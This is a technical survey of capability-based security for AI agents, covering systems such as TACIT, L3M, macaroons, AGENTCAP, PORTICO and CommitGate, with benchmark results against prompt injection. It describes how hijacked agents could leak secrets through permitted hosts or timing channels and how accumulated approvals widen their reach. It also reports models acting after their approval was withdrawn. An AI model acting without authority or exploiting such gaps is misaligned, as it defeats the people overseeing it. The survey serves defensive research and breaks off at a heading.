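TACIT stands for Tracked Agent Capabilities In Types. An agent that uses it writes short programs in Scala 3, a general-purpose programming language, instead of calling tools directly. Each program goes through three steps:

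1. The agent sends the program to TACIT.
2. The Scala compiler checks the program's types. If it finds an error, nothing runs, and the agent receives the error message and can try again.
3. TACIT runs the program, which can reach files, the network and other processes only through TACIT's library.

In ordinary Scala, the type of a function describes what it takes and what it returns. An extension called capture checking adds a capture set, which lists the capabilities the function may use. In this example, `f` is a capability to write to a file:

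```scala
val log:   String ->{f} Unit = s => f.write(s)   // accepted
val quiet: String -> Unit    = s => f.write(s)   // rejected
```

Both functions take some text and write it to the file. The compiler accepts the first because its type has `f` in its capture set. The plain arrow in the second type means that the function is pure, which here means it uses no capabilities, so the compiler rejects the code for using `f`.

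A capture set includes every capability the function uses and may include some it never uses. It is therefore an upper bound on authority, like the bounds based on references, but the compiler computes it separately for each function.

A program in ordinary Scala can hide a capability from the type checker by converting a value to a different type without a check, or by using reflection, which finds parts of a program by name while it runs. TACIT compiles agents' code in "safe mode", which forbids both. Safe mode also allows only library functions that the compiler or a programmer has marked as safe.

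### Capabilities that cannot outlive their block

An agent that needs files opens a block of code, and the library creates a file-system capability that works only inside it:

```scala
requestFileSystem("/data") { fs =>         // accepted
  fs.access("notes.txt").read()
}

requestFileSystem("/data") { fs =>         // rejected
  () => fs.access("notes.txt").read()
}
```

The first block reads the file and returns its text. The second returns a function that would read the file later. That function's type would have to list `fs`, but `fs` doesn't exist outside the block, so the compiler rejects the program.

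Unlike Miller's caretaker, this limit also covers any file handle obtained inside the block, because the handle's type lists the file system it came from. In one test, an agent tried to return a list of file handles from a block, and the compiler rejected the code for this reason.

These blocks alone don't determine what an agent may reach, because the agent's own program names the directory it wants, and the published function requires only a general input and output capability that the program already has. The same is true of network hosts and external commands. A limit on the whole agent therefore depends on which requests the library grants, or on a person giving the agent a fixed set of capabilities. In one scenario from Odersky and colleagues, an agent that compares contracts can access only a document database, an output file and two harmless tools.

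### Secrets that the agent handles but never sees

Users can mark certain folders as classified. When an agent reads a file from one, the library returns the text inside a wrapper called `Classified`. The agent can process the contents by passing a function to the wrapper's `map` method, which accepts only pure functions:

```scala
val secret = readClassified("key.txt")

secret.map(s => s.toUpperCase)        // accepted
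secret.map(s => { f.write(s); s })    // rejected
```

The first function changes the text to capitals, and `map` puts the result in a new wrapper. The second also writes the text to a file, so its capture set contains `f`, and the compiler rejects it. The same rule stops a function passed to `map` from printing the text, sending it over the network or opening a new file-system block.

If the agent prints a wrapped value, it sees `Classified(****)` while the user sees the real contents on their screen. The wrapper stays in place through a long conversation, so an agent could summarise a contract in one turn and count the summary's characters in the next, and only the user would see either result.

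When a task requires a language model to read secret text, TACIT can send the wrapped text to a second model that the user trusts, running on the user's own computer. This model has no tools, and its answer comes back wrapped. A hostile instruction hidden in a classified contract could spoil the second model's summary, but it never reaches the model that holds the capabilities.

A program could also reveal a secret by failing in a way that depends on the secret. TACIT catches these errors and turns them into ordinary values, which it can wrap like any others.

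### What TACIT's guarantee depends on

TACIT's trusted base includes the Scala compiler, the library, the software that runs the compiled code and the optional local model. The library and the other reusable parts come to about 1,000 lines of Scala. The trusted base doesn't include the main model, the code it writes or anything it reads.

Researchers have proved properties of capture checking for small core languages, but not for the compiler itself. In *System Capybara*, Xu, Bračevac and colleagues (2026) used the proof assistant Lean to show that well-typed programs in one such language read, write and use up only what their types authorise. *Classifying Capabilities (Extended Version)* (2026) gives a similar machine-checked proof for an extension that groups capabilities by kind. Odersky and colleagues say it would take a further argument to establish that safe mode provides the properties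 they rely on. Safe mode is also new, and when the software company VirtusLab described it in *Safe Scala*, it was available only in nightly builds, which are unfinished versions of the compiler published for testing.

Three kinds of failure fall outside the guarantee even if all this software is correct:

- Side channels: a pure function's running time can still reveal something about the secret, and repeated runs can reveal more.
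- External commands: if a program starts another process, the type checker has no control over what that process does. TACIT can only check the command against a list, so Odersky and colleagues recommend adding a sandbox where security is critical.
- Mistakes: the agent can still produce a wrong answer or choose the wrong action among those available.

The wrapper also protects only files that somebody has marked as classified. The agent reads a forgotten password file like any other text.

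### How TACIT performed in tests

To test the wrapper, Odersky and colleagues gave agents a small software project with a folder of secret keys, a database and confidential documents. They paired each of 12 ordinary tasks with 10 prompt injections, for 120 trials. The injections included fake system messages and ready-made code for reading the secrets. In 11 more trials, the user's own request was malicious. Five asked for secrets directly, and six used a pretext, such as an administrator's emergency.

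Each model ran all 131 trials twice, once with the secrets wrapped and once with them in plain text. A trial counted as secure if no secret appeared in the agent's output.

| Model | Secrets | Secure, injections | Secure, malicious requests | Secure, all 131 | Ordinary tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Wrapped | 100% | 100% | 100% | 99.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Plain | 100% | 81.8% | 98.5% | 83.3% |
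| MiniMax M2.5 | Wrapped | 100% | 100% | 100% | 90.0% |
| MiniMax M2.5 | Plain | 97.5% | 27.3% | 91.6% | 88.3% |

Without the wrapper, Claude leaked secrets in two trials and MiniMax in eleven. With it, neither model leaked anything.

These trials alone would be weak evidence of perfect security. If the trials were independent, a system that leaked 2% of the time would still have about a 1 in 14 chance of getting through 131 trials without a leak. The type checker is a stronger reason to expect no leaks, because it rejects an impure function whichever model wrote it. The trials mainly show that the implementation works as designed on these attacks and that agents can still do useful work with wrapped data.

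Odersky and colleagues also adapted AgentDojo, a standard set of prompt injection tests in which agents handle banking, office work, messaging and travel. Across 963 trials with each of two models, the benchmark recorded one successful attack. In that trial, a user had asked for one hotel, and an attacker had planted a recommendation for another in its reviews. The agent booked the right hotel but quoted the reviews to the user, and the benchmark counted the mention of the second hotel as a successful attack.

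The adapted version appears to enforce purity less strictly than the original design. According to its instructions to the agent, side effects inside a function passed to `map` happen immediately, and the function for sending money lists no capability. The AgentDojo result is therefore weaker evidence about the wrapper than the purpose-built test is.

Agents performed almost as well when they wrote Scala as when they called tools. τ²-bench (tau2-bench) tests agents on customer service conversations for an airline and a shop. SWE-bench Lite tests them on fixing 300 real software bugs.

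| Model | Interface | τ²-bench, airline | τ²-bench, retail | SWE-bench Lite |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-120b | Tool calls | 43.8% | 53.3% | Not tested |
| gpt-oss-120b | TACIT | 45.2% | 57.0% | Not tested |
| MiniMax M2.5 | Tool calls | 58.4% | 75.1% | 43.3% |
| MiniMax M2.5 | TACIT | 61.0% | 77.5% | 41.7% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | Tool calls | 57.8% | 74.6% | Not tested |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | TACIT | 58.6% | 75.5% | Not tested |

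The τ²-bench scores, averaged over ten runs of each task, all rose slightly with TACIT, perhaps because compiler errors help a model correct itself. Fewer than 8% of programs on that benchmark needed another attempt after a compiler error. The drop on SWE-bench Lite was five faults out of 300.

The same group later built a system, described in *LACUNA* (Zhao, Xu and colleagues, 2026), in which a developer's program calls a model at chosen points. The code the model writes at each point can use only the variables and tools available there, so the developer decides what it can reach. In the paper's AgentDojo tests, 7 of 949 attacks succeeded with one model and 1 of 949 with another. The group notes that an attacker can still steer the model into misusing a capability that the task needs.

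### L3M: from a person's grant to a system call

In *L3M*, Eisenach, George and colleagues (2026) describe a harness, the software that turns a model's requests into actions. They wrote it in Lean 4, which is both a programming language and a proof assistant, so their theorems are about functions in the program that actually runs.

Suppose a user named Alice wants an agent to look things up on one documentation website. Alice's decision takes effect in five steps:

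1. Alice writes a grant, a record with an entry for each kind of authority, such as web access, shell commands and creating other agents. Alice lists the documentation site under web access and leaves shell commands switched off.
2. L3M stores the grant where the agent can't change it. When the agent starts, L3M creates a token for each kind of authority in the grant. These tokens are capabilities, and the network token contains the list of permitted sites.
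3. L3M offers the model only the tools that its tokens cover. The agent gets a tool for fetching web pages but no shell tool.
4. The model asks to fetch a page. The tool compares the address with the list in the token and refuses any other site before it sends a request.
5. A component called a provider checks the address against the token again and makes the system call.

In simplified form, the operation that fetches a page has this type:

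`fetch : NetCap → HttpRequest → Response`

`fetch` takes a network token of type `NetCap` as its first argument, so code without one can't call it. Only the module that defines `NetCap` can create such a token, and a theorem shows that L3M creates tokens only for authority that the grant contains.

Eisenach and colleagues assume that a prompt injection has succeeded and ask what the model could then do. Several kinds of obstacle stand in its way:

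| The model tries to | What stops it | What this rests on |
|---|---|---|
| Write to a file above its own folders, using `..` in the path | L3M has no valid path value for such a file | A theorem about the path's text |
| Reach a system folder through a link in its workspace | The file provider refuses to follow the link | A check during the run |
| Send data to a site outside its grant | The tool and the provider compare the address with the token | A theorem about the check, if the grant lists particular sites |
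| Add network access to its own grant | The file tools reject that path, and no agent can issue a grant to itself | Theorems, if the agent has no unsandboxed shell |
| Forge a token | The code containing the forgery doesn't build | A check when developers build L3M |

An agent's task often includes files that other programs will run, such as a Makefile, which lists commands for building software. If the agent edits the Makefile, L3M won't run it until a person has approved it. L3M records a cryptographic fingerprint of the approved version, so any later edit cancels the approval. L3M can also build from a restricted kind of Makefile without approval, because it writes every command itself.

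### Child agents and lent budgets

An L3M agent can create child agents to work on parts of its task, but must request a grant for each one. L3M compares the request with the parent's grant, entry by entry, and refuses it if any entry is wider. A theorem shows that a new child's grant never exceeds its parent's.

Eisenach and colleagues found a case where the same does not hold for the whole family tree, because a descendant's grant is not inside that of the first agent. Every agent can use its own branches in Git, the version control system that holds L3M's data, without an entry in its grant. If a child receives access to its parent's branches, however, that access appears in the child's grant. The child's grant then has an entry that the parent's lacks, although the child can do nothing that the parent couldn't.

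Under the corrected theorem, every descendant stays within the first agent's grant plus each ancestor's own branches and mail permissions. The theorem covers every set of grants that the agents could create among themselves, but not grants that a person adds later. A descendant can still exceed an ancestor's grant, because a grandparent can give a grandchild something that the parent doesn't have.

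Parents also lend their children a budget, which L3M counts in calls to the model. For one round of lending, Eisenach and colleagues prove:

`sum of the children's limits + what the parent has left ≤ the parent's limit`

Suppose a parent has a limit of 100 calls and has used 20. It lends 30 to one child and 40 to another, which leaves it with 10. The children's 70 and the parent's 10 make 80, which is within the limit. If the parent tried to lend 90, L3M would reject the loan.

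The theorem doesn't cover a whole run. When a child finishes, its loan returns to the parent, which can lend again. If L3M returned calls that the child had already used, the family could exceed its limit a little more with each new child. Eisenach and colleagues have proved that grants stay bounded over many steps, but not yet that budgets do. They say a budget bound for a whole run needs a further invariant covering later loans, returns and updates.

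### Tools that an agent writes for itself

An agent that repeats the same steps can save time by turning them into a tool. For example, to find every unfinished task in a large set of files, it could write a Lean program that searches them all and returns a list, instead of asking the model to read each file. If the program passes L3M's checks, it becomes a tool the next time the agent starts.

L3M makes three checks:

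- Form: the program must be a single expression without features that could run code during checking. It may not contain unsafe operations or create tokens.
- Type: the program must declare which kinds of operation it uses, such as reading files or fetching web pages. Its type gives it no way to use any other kind.
- Grant: the agent's own tokens must cover everything the program declares.

The program that searches files passes the type check if it declares that it reads files. It would fail if it also fetched a web page without declaring this. If it declared web access but the agent had no network token, L3M wouldn't offer it as a tool. When the program runs, L3M gives it only tokens from the agent's grant.

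The type check relies on the same idea as Devriese and colleagues' theorem about effects. Eisenach and colleagues sum up the result as "Capability grows; authority does not", where "capability" means what the agent can work out or automate. A hijacked agent can still use a tool it wrote to misuse its existing access faster.

The theorems cover only parts of the loading process. One shows that an accepted program contains none of the forbidden kinds of syntax, and another that every definition it names directly is on the permitted side. Nothing proves that malicious source code can't affect the computer while Lean is processing it. L3M checks the program's form first because later stages of processing can run code.

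### Where L3M's proofs stop

Each L3M theorem covers one check, and none covers a whole session. Eisenach and colleagues argue informally that the checks work together. By contrast, Sewell and colleagues proved their seL4 theorems for any system call and extended them to any number of calls.

Some guarantees also depend on how developers build L3M. Lean alone doesn't fully prevent code from making system calls or creating tokens through a back door. A separate program, a linter, checks all of L3M's code at each build and rejects such attempts except in a short list of trusted modules. The claim that no one can forge a token therefore depends on the linter, which nobody has proved correct.

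L3M's trusted base is much larger than seL4's. It includes Lean's proof checker and compiler, six small C files, the whole Linux kernel, several standard programs such as Git, and the company that provides the model. It also includes the person who writes the first grant, because L3M enforces that person's choices even if they are bad.

A grant can include an unsandboxed shell, which runs any command with the user's normal rights. This is ambient authority, and the argument for confinement doesn't apply to an agent that has it. By default, a reviewer examines each command but can make mistakes.

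L3M also doesn't hide secrets from the model. An agent that can read a password can copy it into a file and upload that file anywhere the agent's grant allows. Eisenach and colleagues designed a way to measure how much secret information an agent has read, but the current version of L3M doesn't include it.

Users can reduce this risk by dividing the work. For example, a private agent can read a company's source code but has no network access, and a research agent has network access but can't read the code. The private agent sends the research agent one message of fixed length saying what to look up. If the message is *k* bytes long, the research agent can reveal at most 8*k* bits about the code, however many websites it visits. A 100-byte message could still carry three 256-bit keys. The limit also assumes that no information passes between the agents any other way, such as through message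 timing, and L3M doesn't enforce this.

A similar arrangement protects an agent from hostile web pages. A small program gives the page to a new child agent with no project files and no network access, asks the child one question, and converts the reply to "yes", "no" or "unclear". An attacker can still make the answer wrong, but if nothing else gets through, each page can pass at most log₂ 3 (about 1.6) bits to the agent that acts on the answer.

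### What the limits cost on Terminal-Bench

Eisenach and colleagues used the benchmark Terminal-Bench to measure how much work an agent can do under these limits. In Terminal-Bench, an agent completes tasks inside a container, which is an isolated computing environment. They chose 37 tasks and gave every configuration three attempts at each, with a limit of 75 minutes. All the agents used the model Claude Opus 5. For comparison, they ran Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, with its permission checks switched off.

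In the most restricted configurations, every tool was "tame", which in L3M means that L3M can undo the tool's effects or that a token limits its reach in advance. Nobody can undo uploading files to a permitted Git server, but it counts as tame because a token limits its reach.

| Configuration | Tasks solved in three attempts |
|---|---|
| Claude Code, no permission checks | 59.5% |
| L3M with a shell, no review | 41.7% |
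| L3M with only tame tools | 27.0% |
| L3M with only tame tools and no self-written tools | 24.3% |

Eisenach and colleagues conclude that tame tools can do about two thirds of what the shell makes possible. The share is smaller if one counts individual attempts, since the agent with tame tools succeeded 18 times and the one with a shell 34 times. The gain from self-written tools was one task out of 37.

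The gap between Claude Code and L3M with a shell can't be due only to limits on authority, because Eisenach and colleagues hadn't tuned L3M's instructions or its handling of long conversations. Claude Code's shell could also reach the network. The difference between the two middle rows is therefore a better estimate of the loss from removing the shell, though a rough one because there were so few tasks.

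Another test added a second model to review shell commands. The reviewer could call a command safe, object to it or suggest a tame tool for the same job, and the agent could reply. They still disagreed on 2.4% of the commands. In normal use a person would decide these cases, but for the test L3M approved them all in one configuration and rejected them all in another. The agents solved 40.5% and 43.2% of the tasks, close to the 41.7% without review, but made about 85% more model calls per attempt.

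### How the designs compare

TACIT and L3M use type checkers at different points, and they protect different things:

| | TACIT | L3M |
|---|---|---|
| What is checked | Each program the agent submits | Each tool call, and each tool the agent writes |
| When | Before the program runs, with further checks on paths, hosts and commands during the run | When developers build L3M, when an agent starts, and at each call |
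| Trusted code | Scala compiler, library and runtime, and the local model | Lean, the providers, Linux and several standard programs |
| Machine-checked proofs | Core languages behind the type system | Individual checks in the running program |
| Secrets | Hidden from the model if marked as classified | Visible to any agent with permission to read them |
| What a hijacked model can still do | Misuse its capabilities, send unclassified data to permitted hosts, and leak secrets slowly through timing | Misuse anything in its grant, and send whatever it can read to permitted hosts |

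Other designs make all their checks while the agent runs. Zhang (2026), in *Agent libOS*, describes a system that checks every operation against the agent's capabilities, the limits of its task, its budget and any approval the operation needs. It also labels data and checks where the data may go. Zhang tested 119 operations and found no unauthorised effects, but proves no theorems about the system and doesn't claim that it provides a sandbox as strong as an operating system's. *AGENTCAP* (2026) gives agents signed capabilities that expire, and a child agent's capabilities can't exceed its parent's.

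Checks during a run can use information that isn't available earlier, such as how much money an agent has already spent. A type checker can examine what a function would do with any secret before the function receives one, which is how TACIT guarantees that the function passed to `map` cannot send the secret out. TACIT and L3M both need checks before and during a run. TACIT can't determine before a run whether a path leads outside a permitted folder, and L3M can't determine in advance whether a link in a workspace will point somewhere else by the time the agent follows it.

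In either system, the person who sets up the agent has the most influence over the damage a hijacked model can do. If Alice gives an L3M agent a company's source code and access to every website, the agent can publish the code without breaking any rule. TACIT's wrapper would prevent this, but only if someone had marked the code as classified.

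## Does the bound last through delegation and long tasks?

A bound on an agent's authority lasts through any amount of delegation if each step can only narrow the authority it passes on. But if people keep adding grants during a long task, the bound doesn't last, because each new grant can widen it, and people add grants often and seldom remove them.

### A week of approvals

Suppose a user, Alice, works with a coding agent for a week. Each approval stays in force until somebody removes it, and nobody removes any of them.

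| Day | Task | What Alice approves |
|---|---|---|
| Monday | Fix a failing test | Read and edit the project's files |
| Tuesday | Look up an error message | Fetch pages from any website |
| Wednesday | Reproduce a customer's bug | Read the customer database |
| Thursday | Update a library | Install packages, which run their own code |
| Friday | Invite a tester to a call | Send email to any address |

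By Friday evening, an agent that reads strangers' web pages can also read every customer's record and email anyone. Alice would have refused that combination on Monday. But the danger began on Wednesday, because a request to a hostile website can carry customer data in its URL.

A proof about the agent could have been correct every day, but each new approval changed the starting point. Alice also judged each approval separately, but the agent can combine them, and the number of possible pairs grows from 10 with five approvals to 190 with 20.

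Real approval systems accumulate permissions in this way. In *When Consent Outlives Context*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) gave the approval systems of four coding agents a history of 64 ordinary tasks. The systems then let through between 11% and 100% of the later actions that would have needed approval at the start, depending on how broadly each system reused an approval. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of 435 works, found that only 72 dealt with authority. Those 72 offered ways to grant and check permissions, but almost none to withdraw them or let them expire.

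### Macaroons

The bound is easier to maintain through delegation than through long tasks. L3M, for example, never gives a new child agent a wider grant than its parent's. But L3M controls both agents, and many tasks involve online services that share no kernel or harness. Between such services, a capability has to be sent as data, and the receiving service has to detect any tampering.

*Macaroons* (Birgisson, Politz and colleagues, 2014) describes a credential for delegation, called a macaroon, that contains a public identifier, a list of restrictions called caveats, and a signature. Anyone who holds a macaroon can add caveats without contacting the service that issued it, but can't remove them.

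The signature comes from a keyed hash, a function that turns a secret key and a message into a short code. The code doesn't reveal the key, and nobody can produce the code for a new message without the key. Each signature in a macaroon is the key used to compute the next one.

Suppose Alice stores files with an online service, which keeps a secret root key *K*. Alice delegates to an agent, and the agent delegates to a sub-agent. Writing *H*(key, message) for the keyed hash, the chain is:

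| Holder | Caveats | Signature |
|---|---|---|
| Alice | none | *T*₀ = *H*(*K*, identifier) |
| Agent | folder = reports | *T*₁ = *H*(*T*₀, "folder = reports") |
| Sub-agent | folder = reports; operation = read | *T*₂ = *H*(*T*₁, "operation = read") |

Each macaroon carries only its own final signature, so the sub-agent has *T*₂ but not *T*₁ or *T*₀. When the sub-agent asks to read a report, the service recomputes the chain from *K* and the listed caveats and compares the result with *T*₂. It then checks that the request satisfies every caveat.

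A hostile sub-agent that wants to change a report could try three things:

- It deletes "operation = read". The service now expects *T*₁, which the sub-agent can't work out from *T*₂.
- It replaces "read" with "write". The new signature would be *H*(*T*₁, "operation = write"), and computing it requires *T*₁ as the key.
- It adds "operation = write" to the end. It can compute this signature, but no request is both a read and a write, so the new macaroon permits nothing.

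The agent could ignore its instructions and pass its own macaroon to the sub-agent. The sub-agent could then write, but only in the reports folder. No agent below Alice can exceed the limits she set, however long the chain grows.

López-Alt (2013), in *Cryptographic Security of Macaroon Authorization Credentials*, proved a version of this claim. The proof considers an attacker who can collect as many macaroons as it likes, so it also covers holders who pool theirs. The attacker wins by producing a valid macaroon that doesn't extend one it already has. If the keyed hash is secure, an attacker with realistic computing power has a negligible chance of winning.

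Strictly speaking, this check could accept a guessed signature on any attempt. But if the signature is 128 bits long, a billion guesses a second for a century would have about a 1 in 10²⁰ chance of success.

Verifying a macaroon requires its root key, and anyone with that key could also forge one, so only the service that issued the macaroon can verify it. Birgisson and colleagues describe a public-key version that others could verify, but it is slower. On their test machine, a keyed hash took 2.8 microseconds, while a signature using RSA, a common public-key method, took 458.

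### Tokens bound to one agent

A basic macaroon is a bearer credential, so anyone who obtains a copy can use it. This is risky for an AI agent, which might paste the macaroon into an email or a log. A caveat can reduce the risk by requiring that the request come from a particular network address or that the holder prove possession of a private key.

*AGENTCAP* binds every token to one agent and one session, and a gateway in front of the tools rejects the token if any other agent presents it. Each token also has a lifetime and a limit on calls. In the banking policy, for instance, a capability to send money lasts 30 seconds and covers one payment.

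An agent can delegate a token only within its session. The new token must have the same action and resource as its parent, no more time or calls, and fewer remaining levels of delegation. The gateway checks every link back to the original token, so revoking one token also disables everything derived from it. Comparing each child with its parent doesn't by itself stop a parent from giving its full number of calls to each of several children. L3M's rule on the sum of the children's budgets addresses that case.

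Binding also doesn't stop one agent from asking another to act for it. If a worker can't make payments but can message a supervisor that can, the supervisor may become a confused deputy. So *AGENTCAP* also checks where important values came from. It rejects a payment if the recipient's name appears only in untrusted text, such as a document the agent read.

Another rule addresses Alice's problem directly by forbidding an agent to hold certain capabilities together. A program checks these rules before deployment. For a customer service policy with eight capabilities, it examined all 28 pairs and confirmed that no agent could hold both access to sensitive data and a way to send it out. It also found that conflicting rules made the capability to delete customers impossible to obtain.

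*AGENTCAP* includes tests with 949 attacks from AgentDojo and 1,054 from InjecAgent, another set of prompt injection tests:

| Benchmark | Model | Successful attacks, without | Successful attacks, with | Drop in ordinary tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo | GPT-4o | 45.6% | 5.1% | 3.1 points |
| AgentDojo | GPT-5.4 | 33.2% | 0% | 7.2 points |
| InjecAgent | GPT-4o | 23.2% | 8.6% | 3.9 points |
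| InjecAgent | GPT-5.4 | 12.0% | 0% | 2.0 points |

Each figure comes from a single run, and the attackers didn't adapt to the defence. Some of the remaining attacks succeeded because the policy left a value unprotected or a source of text unlabelled. Others aimed only to change what the agent wrote, which a check on tool calls can't prevent.

### Closing a grant when its reason ends

A time limit is a crude way to end a grant, because a subtask may finish long before the limit or run past it. Santos-Grueiro (2026), in *Lingering Authority*, ties each grant to the subtask that justified it. The system, PORTICO, stands between a coding agent and its tools. In one example, the agent has to pass a timeout setting from one program file to another:

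1. A person or a project policy supplies a contract. The agent may edit the first file and run its tests. It may request the second file when it needs it, but may never read the packaging notes.
2. The agent requests the second file. PORTICO finds the matching rule and issues a handle, a reference that works only for this subtask.
3. The agent edits the file through the handle.
4. The tests pass, and PORTICO closes the grant.
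5. If the agent tries the old handle again, PORTICO refuses.

PORTICO runs the tests itself, so the agent can't keep the grant open by claiming that the work is unfinished. Once the grant is closed, the handle no longer works, like a caretaker that its owner has switched off.

Santos-Grueiro compared PORTICO with a version that made the same grants at the same moments but never closed them. In ten runs where the agent later tried to read the file again, PORTICO always refused and the other version always allowed it. In six tests of late writes, PORTICO carried out none and the other version carried out all six. These results follow from the design, so they mainly confirm that the implementation works.

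Across 185 runs of ordinary coding tasks, agents completed 161 with PORTICO and 180 with a fixed list of permitted tools. When PORTICO allowed no requests beyond the starting grant, the success rate fell to 21%, so whoever writes the contract has to anticipate most of what the agent might need. In further tests on real software projects, agents completed all 42 tasks without closing grants but only 31 with them, partly because some grants closed too early.

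### Checking authority when the effect happens

Revocation can also come too late. An agent might read an approval, spend ten minutes preparing a software release, and then publish it. If the owner withdraws the approval in the ninth minute, a service that checked it only at the start will still publish the release.

*Temporary Authority, Permanent Effects* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) proposes checking authority at the moment an effect becomes permanent. The service must check the approval and make the change in one indivisible step. The approval must still be in force and name the exact change, and the facts it was based on must still be true.

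All this evidence must also belong to the same approval. Suppose Alice approves a change to version 7 of a support ticket. The ticket moves to version 8, and Alice approves the change again but then withdraws the second approval. If the system checks separately that an approval is in force and that an approval matches the current version, the first approval passes one check and the second passes the other. The system then accepts the change, although no approval in force covers version 8.

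Santos-Grueiro found 17 published security advisories for three agent products in which an approval and the resulting action didn't match. In 12, the product did something the approval had never covered. In the other five, something relevant had changed since the approval, such as the contents of an approved script. Thirteen of the 17 concern one product, so they don't show how common the problem is.

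Another test measured whether models notice such changes themselves. The instructions told each model to act only while its approval and the conditions behind it still held. During the task, the owner withdrew the approval or changed one of those conditions. The table shows how often the model then completed the task without authority, when the service had no check of its own:

| Model | No signal | Told of the change | Could query the status |
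|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 26 of 36 | 15 of 36 | 26 of 36 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 34 of 36 | 10 of 36 | 32 of 36 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 25 of 36 | 1 of 36 | 2 of 36 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 17 of 22 | 0 of 23 | 17 of 27 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 30 of 36 | 0 of 36 | 22 of 36 |

Fable's totals are smaller because its provider refused some requests. Three of the models almost always obeyed a notice, but even an obedient model can't respond to a change that happens after it last looked, so the service has to make the final check.

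Santos-Grueiro's system for this, CommitGate, has a formal model in Lean. In the model, approvals can disappear and facts can change in any way between any two steps. The main theorem is that after any number of steps, every recorded change had a complete and current approval when it took effect. The proof assumes that every change goes through the checking service, that each check and change is indivisible, and that the policy lists every fact that matters. Nobody has proved that the Python services match the model.

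Two separate companies usually can't check and act in one indivisible step, so the approval service issues a short-lived, single-use reservation for one exact change. If Alice then withdraws the approval, the reservation still works until it expires. If the reservation lasts τ seconds and each service's clock is within ε seconds of the true time, it can be used at most τ + 2ε seconds after it is issued. With clocks accurate to a millisecond, a ten-second reservation could therefore still be used about ten seconds after Alice withdraws the approval.

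An agent that retries a request after a network failure might also turn one approval into two payments. *Beyond Single-Use Tokens* (2026) describes CapLease, which keeps a lasting record of each confirmation and how much of it the agent has used. A repeated request, even from a new session, returns the existing record and adds no allowance.

### What revocation can't undo

Revocation stops future use but doesn't recall a sent message or reverse a completed payment, and a copied password works until somebody changes it. Both of Santos-Grueiro's systems have this limit. Under PORTICO, whatever the model has read stays in its memory, and CommitGate's guarantee doesn't cover information that has already got out.

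An agent's permissions can therefore shrink while its knowledge keeps growing. Suppose Alice had revoked access to the customer database on Wednesday night. If the agent had copied some records into its notes, it could still email them on Friday. A rule against holding both capabilities at once wouldn't prevent this, because the agent never does. An analyst who wants to bound what an agent can reveal has to count everything it has ever been able to read, unless somebody erases its memory and notes between tasks.

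### Who chooses the narrow grants?

Short, narrow grants require many decisions, and the person making them may tire of the prompts. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* calls this "approval fatigue". According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, users approve 97% of that coding agent's permission prompts. Most prompts probably concern safe commands, so the 97% doesn't prove carelessness, and Anthropic published it to justify asking less often. Tying each approval to a single task would have prevented Alice's accumulation, but it brings the repeated prompts back.

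The alternative is to let a model propose each grant while something else enforces a limit. *LLM Agent Capabilities Should Follow Task Intent and Context Source* (Zheng, Zhang and Mao, 2026) describes a system called IntentCap that does this. In the paper's example, a user asks an agent to extract tables from two PDFs and report the results in a GitHub repository that the user names. The model proposes a lease, a short-lived capability for one action, such as creating one report in that repository. An ordinary program then checks that the repository's name came from the user's request. If hidden text in a PDF has caused the model to name a different repository, the program rejects the lease.

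Zheng and colleagues replayed 3,746 security-sensitive events from four benchmarks through IntentCap's checker, and it accepted no unsafe ones. When they changed the checker to trust every source of text equally, it accepted 3,593 of the 3,823 events it should have rejected. They haven't yet tested IntentCap against live attacks or attackers who know how it works.

Zhang and Zhang (2026), in *Are You Still the Agent I Authorized?*, state the general principle. The user fixes a ceiling *B*, the set of all effects the agent may ever cause under a grant. The agent's software can propose any active authority, and a monitor outside the agent's control keeps only the part inside the ceiling:

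`active authority = proposed authority ∩ B`

An agent can gain more of *B* by performing well, but nothing it does can enlarge *B*. The monitor also suspends the grant if the agent changes in a way the user didn't allow for, such as by switching models.

The systems differ in how much they leave to the model:

| System | What people fix | What the model can choose |
|---|---|---|
| Macaroons | The rights in the first token | Extra restrictions when it delegates |
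| *AGENTCAP* | The policy for issuing tokens | Which permitted capability to request, and for which listed purpose |
| PORTICO | The contract, including what the agent may request | When to request it |
| CommitGate | The policy and each approval | Which change to attempt |
| IntentCap | The files, destinations and approvals in the request | A narrower lease for each action |
| Fixed ceiling | The ceiling and the changes a grant survives | Which authority to propose below the ceiling |

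None of these limits stops a person from adding another grant. Zhang and Zhang prove that every effect lies within at least one ceiling that the user issued. After *n* grants, the bound is therefore the union of all the ceilings:

`B₁ ∪ B₂ ∪ … ∪ Bₙ`

Alice's five approvals satisfy this theorem. An agent that emails the customer database to a stranger also satisfies it, because reading the database is within Wednesday's ceiling and sending the email is within Friday's. Zhang and Zhang note that their theorem doesn't cover information that passes between effects the user permitted separately.

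To bound what the agent can do over the whole week, Alice would have to set one limit on Monday that no later approval could exceed. She would also need a rule that an agent which has ever read customer data can't send anything outside the company. Under that rule, she would have to write Friday's invitation herself or give the job to a different agent.

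## What harm can an agent do within its authority?

An agent can do any harm that its permitted actions can cause when an attacker chooses the details. If Alice lets an agent pay bills, it can pay an attacker, even with a valid proof that it can reach nothing beyond the payment function.

In a test on seL4, giving agents only the functions their tasks needed cut successful attacks from 48% to 7%. Every attack that still succeeded used one of those functions. Several newer systems therefore check the details of each call, or where those details came from.

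### Agents and tools as separate programs

Alhindi (2026), in *Taming AI Agents with seL4*, runs every agent and every tool in its own protection domain, a program with its own memory and its own capabilities. The running example is a team of five agents that pays a small firm's suppliers. The design has three main parts:

- Tool calls: an agent needs a capability for a channel to call a tool. The bank tool has a separate channel for each of its four functions, so the approval agent can approve a payment but not make it, and the payment agent can make it but not approve it.
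- Handing over work: two agents that may work together share a pair of memory regions, one for each direction. Each agent can write to only one of them. Agents without such a link can't send each other messages directly.
- Identity: the kernel attaches a number, called a badge, to every call. The agent can't change its badge, so a hijacked email agent can't approve a payment in the approval agent's name.

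Each agent also has its own budget of processor time, and a tool uses its caller's budget while handling a request. A hijacked agent that floods a tool with requests therefore uses up only its own time.

A policy file fixes all the channels and links before the system starts, and nothing can add to them later. This keeps grants from building up as they did in Alice's week of approvals, but it also prevents agents from creating new agents as they work. The language model runs outside seL4, and a relay program passes text between it and the agents.

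### The AgentDojo test

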